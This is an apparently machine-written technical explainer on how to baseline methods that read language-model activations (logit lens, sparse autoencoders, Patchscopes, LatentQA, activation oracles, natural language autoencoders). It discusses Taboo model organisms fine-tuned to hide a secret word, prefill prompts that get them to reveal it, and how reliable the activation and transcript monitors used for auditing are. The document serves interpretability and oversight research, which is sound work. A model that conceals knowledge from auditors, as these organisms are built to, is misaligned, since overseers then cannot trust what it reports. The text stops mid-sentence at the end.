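# Prior-only and black-box baselines for methods that read a language model's activations

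## What activation readers do and what they must be compared with

A large language model produces text by turning words into long lists of numbers, changing those numbers in many steps and turning the result back into words. Activation readers convert the intermediate numbers, called activations, into something a person can use, such as a word, a label, an answer to a question or a description. A model may hold information that its output does not show, such as a fact it has learned to withhold, and researchers build activation readers so that auditors can look for that information without relying on what the model writes.

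Such methods are hard to score. An activation reader that gives the right answer may have found it in the activations, but it may also have guessed a likely answer, or recovered the words the model had just processed and worked from those. In the last case, anyone with the text could have done the same more easily. The reader's score therefore means little until someone has tried guessing and working from the text on the same items.

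### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) gives the dimensions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and its largest version replaces each input token with a vector of 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through 48 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, mostly by adding a correction, and keeps its length the same. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

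An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. A model with 48 layers computes 1,440 activations for a text of thirty tokens. Each activation also depends on earlier tokens, so it can carry information about much of the preceding text. The target model is the model whose activations someone wants to read.

One target model will serve as the example throughout. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B (trained it further on a small dataset) to play a version of the board game Taboo. The model gives hints about a secret word but never says the word or confirms a correct guess. Neither the training conversations nor the prompt contains the word, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. The researchers made twenty versions, each with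 a different word from a list of 1,000 common English nouns. A model organism is a model like this, in which researchers plant a secret or fault so that they can test methods against a known answer.

### How the readers work

The logit lens is the simplest reader. It takes an activation $h$ from a middle layer and applies the conversion that the model itself uses only at the end:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

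Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and $p$ gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the middle layers already yield sensible guesses at the next token, which later layers refine. In the Taboo model whose secret word is "smile", Cywiński and colleagues saw the probability of "smile" peak around layers 30 to 37 while the model wrote hints that did not contain the word. Their method averages each token's probability at layer 32 over the response, discards the tokens the model wrote, and reports the remaining token with the highest average. Because it reports a single token, the method would be poorly suited to finding a secret of several words or a hidden goal.

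Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. Someone has to label them, usually by looking at the texts on which a feature is most active. For Taboo, the researchers used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and feature 9936, which matched "smile", was strongly active on several tokens of the hints. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, multiplies a feature's average activity on the chosen tokens by $\log(1/d_f)$, where $d_f$ is how often the feature is active in general. This ranks rare features above those that are active on nearly every text.

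Both methods return items from a fixed list. A verbalizer is an activation reader that is itself a language model and answers in free text. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, showed how to get one without training. They run the target model on a text and save one activation. They then start a second run on a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", replace the activation at X with the saved one, and let the model finish. If the second run uses a different model, a learned mapping first converts the activation. The logit lens is a special case in which the saved activation goes straight to the last layer. SelfIE is a similar method; the version that *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tests copies the activation into five neighbouring positions.

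Moving an activation into a new prompt ensures that nothing else from the original text comes with it, but the answer may still not have been in the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the patch can add information of their own. Most of the comparisons below exist because of this possibility.

An ordinary model has also not been trained on mid-layer vectors in the place where Patchscopes inserts them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents fine-tuning as the remedy, and *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gives a method. A separate language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about that prompt. The researchers run the target model on the prompt and store its activations. Another model, the decoder, is then trained to answer the questions from those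 activations, much as image models learn from pictures paired with questions. LatentQA gives the decoder the activations of all tokens at one layer, whereas Patchscopes typically patches in the activation of a single token. With the Taboo model, one would inject the activations from a hint and ask the decoder which word the assistant has in mind.

Activation oracles extend this recipe to many kinds of question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the LatentQA questions and added seven classification datasets, recast as yes/no questions, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to twenty tokens that came before or after the activations. The mixture has about a million examples. The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer, then one placeholder token per activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, each placeholder's vector $h_i$ changes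 as follows:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The method divides $v_i$, the activation from the target model, by its own length and multiplies it by the length of $h_i$, the vector already in place. The added vector is then exactly as long as $h_i$, whichever layer $v_i$ came from. The team added the vector instead of overwriting the placeholder because overwriting made the oracle's activations grow excessively during training. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, before it was fine-tuned to hold a secret, so both a Taboo model and its secret word are new to the oracle.

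Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do without questions. An NLA is a pair of models: the verbalizer writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both to make the squared error small:

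$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. Two untrained copies of the target model produce nonsense in these roles, so the team first fine-tunes them on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. The descriptions account for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations after this fine-tuning, and 60 to 80 percent after full training. The objective does not require a description to be true. A description may get the theme right and the particulars wrong, for example by naming a king of the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. The initial fine-tuning also matters for what follows, because it means an NLA starts out as a summariser of nearby text.

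### The comparisons

Researchers documented a version of this problem in 2018 in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67 percent of a standard test set correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always giving the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that hypothesis-only models significantly outperformed the same kind of most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets.

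The best full model in the first of these studies scored 86.5 percent. Its uplift, meaning its score minus a named baseline's score on the same items, depended heavily on the baseline. It was 52 points over always choosing the most common label, and just under 20 over a model given only the hypothesis.

The choice of baseline is wider for activation readers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) writes an oracle as $O(y \mid q, H(x))$, a probability distribution over answers $y$ given a question $q$ and the activations $H(x)$ that the target model computes on a text $x$. Most of the baselines replace $H(x)$ with something easier to obtain.

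| Comparison | What the guesser gets | Taboo version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The list of possible answers | A random noun from the 1,000 |
| Most common answer | How often each answer is correct | The same noun for every model |
| Question alone | $q$, with no activations injected | An oracle answers "What is the secret word?" over unaltered placeholders |
| Text, untrained model | $q$ and $x$ | An ordinary chat model guesses from the hints |
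| Text, trained model | $q$ and $x$, after training like the reader's | A model with the oracle's training, but on text, guesses from the hints |
| Reconstructed text | $q$ and a version of $x$ rebuilt from $H(x)$ | A chat model guesses from hints that another model rebuilt |
| Target model asked | The target's own inputs and outputs | The Taboo model gets the question, or has to continue "My secret word is" |

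Beating chance rules out only luck, and the chance level itself takes some care to work out. A single random guess from the Taboo list is right one time in a thousand. But a method that offers five candidates on each of ten prompts, and counts as successful if any of them is right, has up to fifty guesses, which raises chance to as much as 5 percent. Shorter lists raise it too. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, got higher accuracy on secret words when the oracle scored a set of listed candidates than when it wrote freely, and the two figures need to be compared with different chance levels. On yes/no questions, accuracy can understate what an oracle detects. An oracle that always answers "No" scores exactly 50 percent on a balanced set, even if it gives "Yes" a clearly higher probability on the items where "Yes" is correct. Bauer,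 De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, observed this habit and recommend replacing accuracy with the area under the ROC curve, which uses those probabilities.

A prior-only baseline guesses from the question and the frequency of answers, without using activations or text. The simplest one always gives the most common answer. Each of the twenty Taboo models has a different word, so a constant guess can be right for at most one of them. Answers in other datasets are far less evenly distributed, and on one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, a constant answer scores 85 percent.

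One baseline gives the verbalizer the question alone, with no activations injected. This measures the combined effect of two things that help it answer without activations: it has read much of what the target model has read, and the question's wording narrows down the answer. The wording can give away more than one expects when a language model wrote the questions, as in LatentQA. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that inference datasets written by language models contain the same kind of shortcut as those written by people. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that this check should be standard for activation oracles. However, an oracle that always had activations in training may do badly with unaltered placeholders simply because they are unfamiliar, which would make the normal run look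 better by comparison.

Comparing against activations from the wrong model avoids this weakness, and it also works for NLAs, which take no question. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often the descriptions of each model organism mention that organism's word and the other organisms' words. If a reader mentions "gold" equally often for every organism, its mentions of "gold" for the organism whose word is "gold" are not evidence that it is reading the activations.

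One baseline gives the input text to a chat model with no extra training. If that model can answer from the text, a correct answer from the activations is no evidence that the reader found anything more. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, run this baseline by joining the original input to the question and passing both to the same model that serves as target and verbalizer. For Taboo, the result depends heavily on which text is used. The hints are supposed to identify the word, and a separate model that saw only the hints named it in more than half of its attempts. A reader that finds "smile" in activations taken over the hints may therefore have only guessed the word from the hints. Activations taken over a prompt and a refusal that contain no hints make a much harder test, because the text offers almost nothing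 to guess from.

The activation reader and the black-box baseline should also get similar amounts of input. Bauer and colleagues warn against comparing an oracle that gets a single activation with a model that gets the whole text, and advise giving the oracle activations from at least twenty tokens.

One baseline gives the input text to a model that has had the same training as the activation reader. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it appears within the first twenty tokens of output. This rule favours a verbalizer fine-tuned to answer briefly, because untrained chat models are wordy. They therefore also train a model on the LatentQA questions, with text in place of the activations. If a reader beats this model, its lead comes from something other than practice at answering.

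Such a text reader also guards against mistaking an oracle's inference for the target model's belief. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user but never combines them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine the facts itself and report a belief that the target model never formed. If the text reader also infers from the same conversation that the user is Irish, the oracle's answer doesn't support any claim about the target model's beliefs.

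What a text reader can do is relevant to judging a verbalizer, even though the verbalizer never sees the text, because the verbalizer can reconstruct the input from the activations and answer from the reconstruction. This is called text inversion. Activation oracles are trained on a similar task. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) report in *current activation oracles are hard to use* that about 600,000 of the oracles' training examples ask for words before or after a given position. Li and colleagues use separate models for the two steps of text inversion. They train one model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from the activations at layer 15, then give its output, errors included, to another model that has no access to activations.

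If the verbalizer only ties with this baseline, the recovered text is enough to explain its score. A win is harder to interpret, because reconstruction gets worse on text unlike the training passages, and a poor reconstruction is easy to beat. This baseline often scores lower than a baseline given the full text, but it comes later in the order because it starts from the activations, as the verbalizer does.

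In the Taboo versions of the text baselines, the guesser is a model that never learned the secret word, which is stored in the Taboo model's fine-tuned weights. A reader could therefore beat every one of these baselines and still give an auditor only what a well-chosen prompt to the target model would have revealed. Li and colleagues call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internals but not through black-box access such as prompting. Testing for privileged information requires black-box elicitation, which means getting the answer from the target model using only its inputs and outputs.

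Asking the target model can involve more than plain questions. The methods that Cywiński and colleagues class as black-box include writing the opening of the model's reply and letting it continue, making it generate the user's side of the conversation, and filling the prompt with examples of assistants that give their secrets away. Plain questions never got a Taboo model to reveal its secret word, but starting its reply with "My secret word is" after three turns of the game did so in more than half of the attempts. Any uplift over asking the target model therefore depends on how it was asked, and a better prompt could shrink it.

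## When activations can tell more than the text

An activation reader can outperform a model that sees only the text for two reasons. The target model's weights may contain facts that the text-only model lacks, or the target model may have computed something from the text that the text-only model cannot. If nobody has altered the activations, these are the only possible sources of an advantage, because the weights and the text together determine every activation.

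### What the weights and the text determine

A model usually picks its next token at random. Once it has picked one, though, that token is part of the text, and computing the activations involves no further randomness. If $x$ is the text up to and including a given token and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the activation at that token is

$$h = f_\theta(x)$$

A model computes the activation $h$ at each position from only that position and the ones before it, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out. Anyone with the weights and the text can therefore recompute $h$. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* to train monitors, which here are activation readers that answer one yes/no question about a model's behaviour. Instead of saving the activations from the original runs, they fed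 the same tokens through the target model a second time. Monitors trained on the recomputed activations did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on saved ones.

Before verbalizers existed, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) made the same argument about probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. The paper proves that the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, contain no more information about such a property than the sentence itself does. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which computing on data can lose information but cannot add any.

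Conditional information puts the argument in a form that fits activation readers. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about an answer $Y$, in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has the text $X$. (From here on, $H$ means entropy and $h$ means activations.) For someone who has both the text and the weights $\Theta$, the activations add

$$I(Y; h \mid X, \Theta) = H(Y \mid X, \Theta) - H(Y \mid X, \Theta, h) = 0$$

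The two terms are equal because anyone who has $X$ and $\Theta$ can compute $h$, given enough time. For someone who has only the text, the activations can add something, up to a limit:

$$I(Y; h \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, h) \le I(Y; \Theta \mid X)$$

The right-hand side is the information the weights would add to the text. Suppose an auditor receives one of the twenty Taboo models at random and a prompt that contains no hints. The text leaves all twenty words equally likely, so the uncertainty is $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. Activations that revealed the word would supply all 4.3 bits, and so would the weights if the auditor could work out what they compute.

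*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token, so that one vector identifies the entire prompt. Two prompts can still produce the same activations if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding or rounds the model's numbers coarsely. The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. It tries vocabulary items in the first position until the computed activation matches the observed one, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. For a single model with known weights, then, the text and the activations hold the same information about any question, so entropy gives no basis for ranking one above the other.

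All of this assumes that nobody alters the activations during the run. Oldfield and colleagues also tested monitors on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B after either adding a random vector to an activation or subtracting it, choosing the sign at random each time. The sign could not be inferred from the text, even with the model's weights, but monitors trained to report it succeeded. This proves that a method that reads activations can detect information present only there, though an auditor who examines an unaltered model never faces this situation.

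### Work that a text reader cannot repeat

Entropy takes no account of how hard a computation is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. With unlimited computation one could decrypt them, so on the standard definition they carry a great deal of information about the sender's plans. To someone who cannot decrypt them they are worth next to nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define uncertainty relative to what the reader is able to compute:

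$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

The set $\mathcal{V}$, called the predictive family, contains every prediction rule open to the reader, for example all linear classifiers. A rule $f$ looks at the input $x$ and gives a probability to each possible answer, and $f[x](y)$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer $y$. The negative logarithm turns that into a penalty, which grows as the probability shrinks. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over all items, and $\inf$ picks out the lowest average that any rule in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach. Usable information is the drop in this penalty that comes from seeing the input:

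$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for no input, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the penalty for the best guess based only on how often each answer occurs. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary information.

Under this definition, computation can increase information, as decryption does. This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because computing a feature "can only make existing information more usable" (*Data Checklist*, 2024). *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations can contain a lot of information but little usable information if they encode an answer in a very convoluted form.

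What matters for activation readers is how much the activations add for someone who already has the text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to cover this kind of case. With the text as the baseline, their quantity is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, h)$$

The penalty with the text alone minus the penalty with both the text and the activations can be above zero, even for a single model with known weights. Suppose a prompt contains the number 8,051 and the task is to predict its smallest prime factor. The text determines the answer, 83, but a text reader that cannot factor numbers can only guess. If the target model has found the factor, a simple reader may be able to get it from the activations.

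Enlarging the predictive family can lower $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ but never raise it, because the original rules remain available. If activations have an advantage over the text because of computation the model has done, that advantage is relative to a particular text reader, and a stronger one may remove it. An advantage that comes from facts in the model's weights is harder to remove, because more computation on the same text does not supply a fact the reader never learned.

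Uplift is a cruder measure than conditional usable information. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of activations that encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so a probe on these activations scores worse than a probe on the words alone, and the uplift is negative even though the activations contain exactly the information the words lack. They instead compare a probe trained on the baseline joined to the activations with one trained on the baseline joined to a row of zeros. Similarly, an activation reader that only ties with a text reader may still use information the text reader lacks, and testing for this requires a reader that gets both inputs.

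### How much each source adds in practice

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that facts in the weights gave a measurable but small advantage. They trained probes to predict, from the activations at the end of a question, whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read the target model's own activations, and others read those of a different model of similar size on the same question. The other model has the text and can do comparable computation, but its weights hold different facts. The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

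Over all questions, the target's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than another model's activations did. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because models tend to get the same questions right. Pairs of models agreed on about 80 percent of the factual questions, so a probe could predict the target's success quite well from signs of the other model's success. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model had answered correctly and the other had not. On the factual questions, the target's own activations now gave better predictions for every model and dataset. On mathematics they did not, which fits the idea that the difficulty of a mathematics problem comes from the problem itself, so any capable model can detect it.

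The lead was modest. In a version of the analysis with a fourth, larger model, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 on trivia questions, measured in area under the ROC curve. That area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Oldfield and colleagues come close to isolating the role of computation. Their target models answered moral questions after the user had hinted at a preferred answer, and monitors predicted whether the answer would have been different without the hint. Some monitors read the original activations, while others read activations from a replay that packed the same words into a single user message, added an instruction before the conversation, or paraphrased it. Every monitor ran on the target model's own weights, so a difference in stored facts cannot explain any gap between them. In the two replays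 that kept the wording, the monitors also had the full original text and, with unlimited computation, could have reproduced the original run exactly.

Monitors using the two word-for-word replays nearly matched those using the original activations, averaging 0.95 to 0.97 across four models, compared with 0.96 to 0.98. With the paraphrase, which changes the text itself, the range fell to 0.87 to 0.91. On this task and a second one about prompt injection, the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. The lead tended to be larger on questions where rewording the prompt changed what the model did, which is where one would expect an altered replay to be the poorest substitute.

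### Claims that the transcript settles

A test can only reveal an advantage if its questions leave room for one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes this precise with sets of claims. Let $\pi$ be one forward pass of the target model, which includes the weights, the input conversation and the computation. $A^{\text{proc}}(\pi)$ is the set of all claims that are true of it. $A_{\text{input}}(\pi)$ contains those that the conversation alone settles, such as "the user asks about trademark compliance". For a monitor that receives the input $m = M(\pi)$, which might be a transcript, an activation or both, the claims it can settle are

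$$A_M(m) = \bigcap \{A^{\text{proc}}(\pi') : M(\pi') = m\}$$

The formula defines the set of claims that are true of every forward pass $\pi'$ that would have given the monitor the same input. For a transcript without hints, the set doesn't include a Taboo model's secret word, because twenty models with twenty different words could have processed the same prompt. If the monitor has the weights as well as the text, only one forward pass fits, so the set contains every true claim about that pass, as in the argument from determinism.

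A monitor that reads the transcript and something else can therefore beat a transcript monitor only on claims in $A_M \setminus A_{\text{input}}$, those that its input settles and the transcript does not. If every claim in a test comes from $A_{\text{input}}$, an ideal transcript monitor gets everything right, and other monitors can at best tie with it. A monitor that reads only activations may do worse, since a single activation need not settle every detail of the conversation. However, the definition assumes unlimited reasoning. A claim about the factors of 8,051 belongs to $A_{\text{input}}$, but an activation reader could still beat a real text reader that is bad at arithmetic on such claims.

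Denamganaï's own experiment does not meet this condition, as the paper acknowledges. It uses a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one activation from each of 40 real conversations with users. The NLA's description of each activation is treated as the true account and compared, one at a time, with up to eight false ones. In each comparison, the NLA's reconstructor builds a vector from each description, and the description whose vector is closer in direction to the real activation is chosen.

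The true account won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the verbalizer had trained together with this same reconstructor, and a rough summary is enough to tell a conversation apart from eight others. In the harder test, the false accounts were near copies of the true one with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The true account won 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. The 95 percent interval, 47.1 to 72.8 percent, includes the chance level of 50 percent.

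The angles between the vectors suggest why. Changing one claim raised the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while substituting the description of a different conversation raised it by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that left every claim true raised it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor is far more sensitive to wording than to truth. The score may also understate what the NLA can do, because the experiment assumes that the original description is correct. If the original detail was already false, there was no true version to choose.

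In these pairs, an altered claim counts as false because its content does not occur in the conversation, so someone reading the conversation could in principle pick the right account every time. Even a perfect NLA score on these pairs would therefore not have shown an advantage over reading the transcript. Denamganaï did not test a transcript reader, and notes that a score near 100 percent for one would make the NLA's result look worse.

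Activations could reveal more than the text when, for example, a secret has been trained into a model's weights. Denamganaï also proposes adding a vector to the activations to shift the model's persona while leaving the transcript unchanged. Two internal states then share one transcript, so a method that reads only the transcript can't tell them apart better than chance. This is close to the injected-vector test of Oldfield and colleagues. A practical weakness is that the altered activations may be unlike any in the verbalizer's training data.

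### Judging a small lead

When a test does allow an activation reader to beat a text reader, the lead is often a few points, and judging it takes some arithmetic. In an invented example with 100 questions and ten possible answers to each, random guessing gets 10 right, always giving the most common answer gets 40, a text reader gets 62 and an activation reader gets 65.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Uplift of the activation reader | Share of the remaining gap closed |
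|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10 | 55 | 61% |
| Most common answer | 40 | 25 | 42% |
| Text reader | 62 | 3 | 8% |

The last column comes from the formula

$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

where $s$ is the reader's score and $b$ the baseline's, both as fractions of 1. With chance as the baseline, this is the chance-adjusted score, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect reader. It makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. The activation reader's chance-adjusted score is $(0.65 - 0.10)/0.90 \approx 0.61$, and the text reader's is 0.58. For Denamganaï's pairs, where chance is 0.5, a raw score of 60.2 percent comes down to about 0.20. Ashuach and colleagues use the same formula with the best other model as the baseline.

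Whether a lead of 3 could be luck depends on how often the two readers disagree. Suppose that both are right on 56 questions and both wrong on 29. The activation reader alone is right on 9, and the text reader alone on 6. McNemar's test ignores the 85 questions on which they fare equally and asks how surprising a split of 9 to 6 would be if each reader were equally likely to win a question that divides them. This is the same as tossing a coin 15 times. The probability of a split at least as uneven, in either direction, is

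$$p = 2 \sum_{k=9}^{15} \binom{15}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{15} \approx 0.61$$

Two equally good readers would therefore differ by at least this much more often than not. With 15 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 12 to 3 for $p$ to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight times as many questions with the same proportions would give 72 wins and 48 losses, and a $p$ of about 0.04. Li and colleagues use this test with a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold as the number of comparisons in a study increases.

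The test also assumes that the questions are independent. The 320 comparisons in Denamganaï's experiment are not independent because they come from only 40 conversations, so Denamganaï calculates the intervals by resampling whole conversations.

A high $p$ does not prove the two readers are interchangeable. In the invented example, someone who always knew which reader to believe would get 71 questions right. Whether a real combination beats either reader alone depends on how their errors are related. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text. It argues that combining the two should improve the score as long as their errors are sufficiently uncorrelated.

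### Finding where information sits

An activation reader that scores no better than a text-only reader may still be useful, because the text does not show where in the model information sits. For this purpose, the relevant comparison is between layers or positions, using the same activation reader throughout, and the text-only reader's score hardly matters. Li and colleagues accept a similar use for questions that the text can answer. Such questions can show whether the model has removed information about its input during processing, but not whether it has added anything from its own knowledge.

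The objection holds better for some readers than for others. Nearly every layer of nearly every model preserves the whole text in principle, so a reader powerful enough to recover the text could answer from any layer, and comparing layers would show no difference. Text inversion experiments suggest that verbalizers may have some of this ability. Locating information requires a weak reader, such as a linear probe, which succeeds only where the information is in a simple form. Pimentel and colleagues, who otherwise recommend the strongest probe available, accept that ease of extraction is a real property of activations and that nobody had yet defined it well. A verbalizer seems poorly suited to measuring ease of extraction because it is a complete language model.

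Even with a weak probe, comparing layers can mislead without a baseline. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and at first found that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. When they gave both the probe and its baseline the input layer as well, they found that information the words alone could not supply persisted much deeper into the network, and that only information available from the word itself had faded. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its word vectors, the ordinary comparison gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. Conditioning on the word vectors changed these to 0.22 and 0.20, halving the difference.

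Ashuach and colleagues compared a model's activations with those of other models at each layer. On factual questions where the models' results differed, the model's own activations were no better than another model's in the early layers. They became reliably better from around layer 10 to 15, and the advantage grew with depth, which would fit a model gradually retrieving facts from its weights. On mathematics, they had no consistent advantage at any layer. Scores from the model's own activations alone could not have shown where the advantage on factual questions begins, because early-layer scores reflect features of the question that any model can represent. The comparison does not show whether the model uses the signal at those depths. Ashuach and colleagues propose to test this by changing the activations and checking whether the model's answers become more or less accurate.

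## Fact questions that the text alone answers

Early tests of verbalizers asked about general knowledge, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. A capable language model can answer such questions from the country's or athlete's name alone, so a text-only baseline is the obvious comparison. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) published the first such baseline for these questions in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, which tested two existing readers. The 2026 paper cited above is a revised version of this study.

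### Six tasks and two models

Every question in the benchmark comes from a triple such as (United States, currency, dollar). The target model reads a fragment of text that mentions the first item, for example "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the activation reader must give the last item. Patchscopes uses one token's activation and a prompt such as "The official currency of x", while the LatentQA reader uses the activations of the whole fragment. In the text-only baseline, Li and colleagues supply the fragment itself along with the question.

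The experiments test all three methods on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct. For each, the target, the verbalizer and the text-only model start out as copies of the same model. A reader's score is its average over activations from the first 15 layers. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Task | Llama: LatentQA | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text | Ministral: LatentQA | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text |
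|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country (128) | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Country a dish comes from (36) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product (864) | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
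| Constellation of a star (176) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

LatentQA ties with the text on Llama and loses to it on Ministral. Patchscopes scores far below the text on both models and doesn't beat it on any task. On Llama, LatentQA beats the text by 7 points on athletes' positions and by 8 on their sports, and Li and colleagues mark both leads as significant. On Ministral, it leads by 2 points on positions, also marked as significant, and by 3 on dishes, a difference of one question out of 36. Constellations account for three quarters of LatentQA's deficit on Ministral.

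The tie on Llama depends on weighting the six tasks equally, as Li and colleagues do, so that the 36 questions about dishes count as much as the 1,344 about positions. If every question counts equally, LatentQA leads on Llama by 0.71 to 0.66, because two thirds of the questions concern athletes. On Ministral the text still leads, by 0.69 to 0.66.

The paper's significance marks also need some caution. On Llama, the text-only model leads by 13 points on dishes, or about five questions. The paper marks this difference as significant, but McNemar's test would give a $p$ of 0.06 even if the two methods had disagreed on only those five questions. The paper's test probably counts each question once per layer, and fifteen attempts at the same question are far from independent.

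The text-only model is a copy of the target, so its weights hold the same facts. It also computes almost the same activations for the fragment as the reader receives, and uses them in its later layers. The baseline therefore amounts to asking the target model, and the reader has no extra facts or computation. The reader can still score higher by extracting more from the same activations, or by answering in a form that the scoring favours.

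### How the scoring tilts the comparison

The limit of 20 tokens per answer should favour the LatentQA reader over wordier chat models. The scoring is also lenient, because an output passes if it contains the right word anywhere, even if it makes little sense. Given a fragment about PlayStation controllers and the prompt "The company which developed", Patchscopes produced "4 Pro is a Sony exclusive", which passes because it contains "Sony".

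Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. In the New Zealand example, the LatentQA reader gave the fifty-cent coin when asked for the official currency, but correctly gave the New Zealand dollar when asked for the monetary unit. Across four rewordings of each question, its accuracy at layer 15 fell by 4.4 points on average, and one rewording cut the score on dishes by as much as 60 percent. Leads of 2 to 8 points over the text alone are not much larger than that average drop.

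Patchscopes benefits from a more generous rule. It inserts the same activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn, which yields 32 answers per question on Llama, and the question counts as correct if any of them is right. The text-only model gets one answer. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of being right by luck, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

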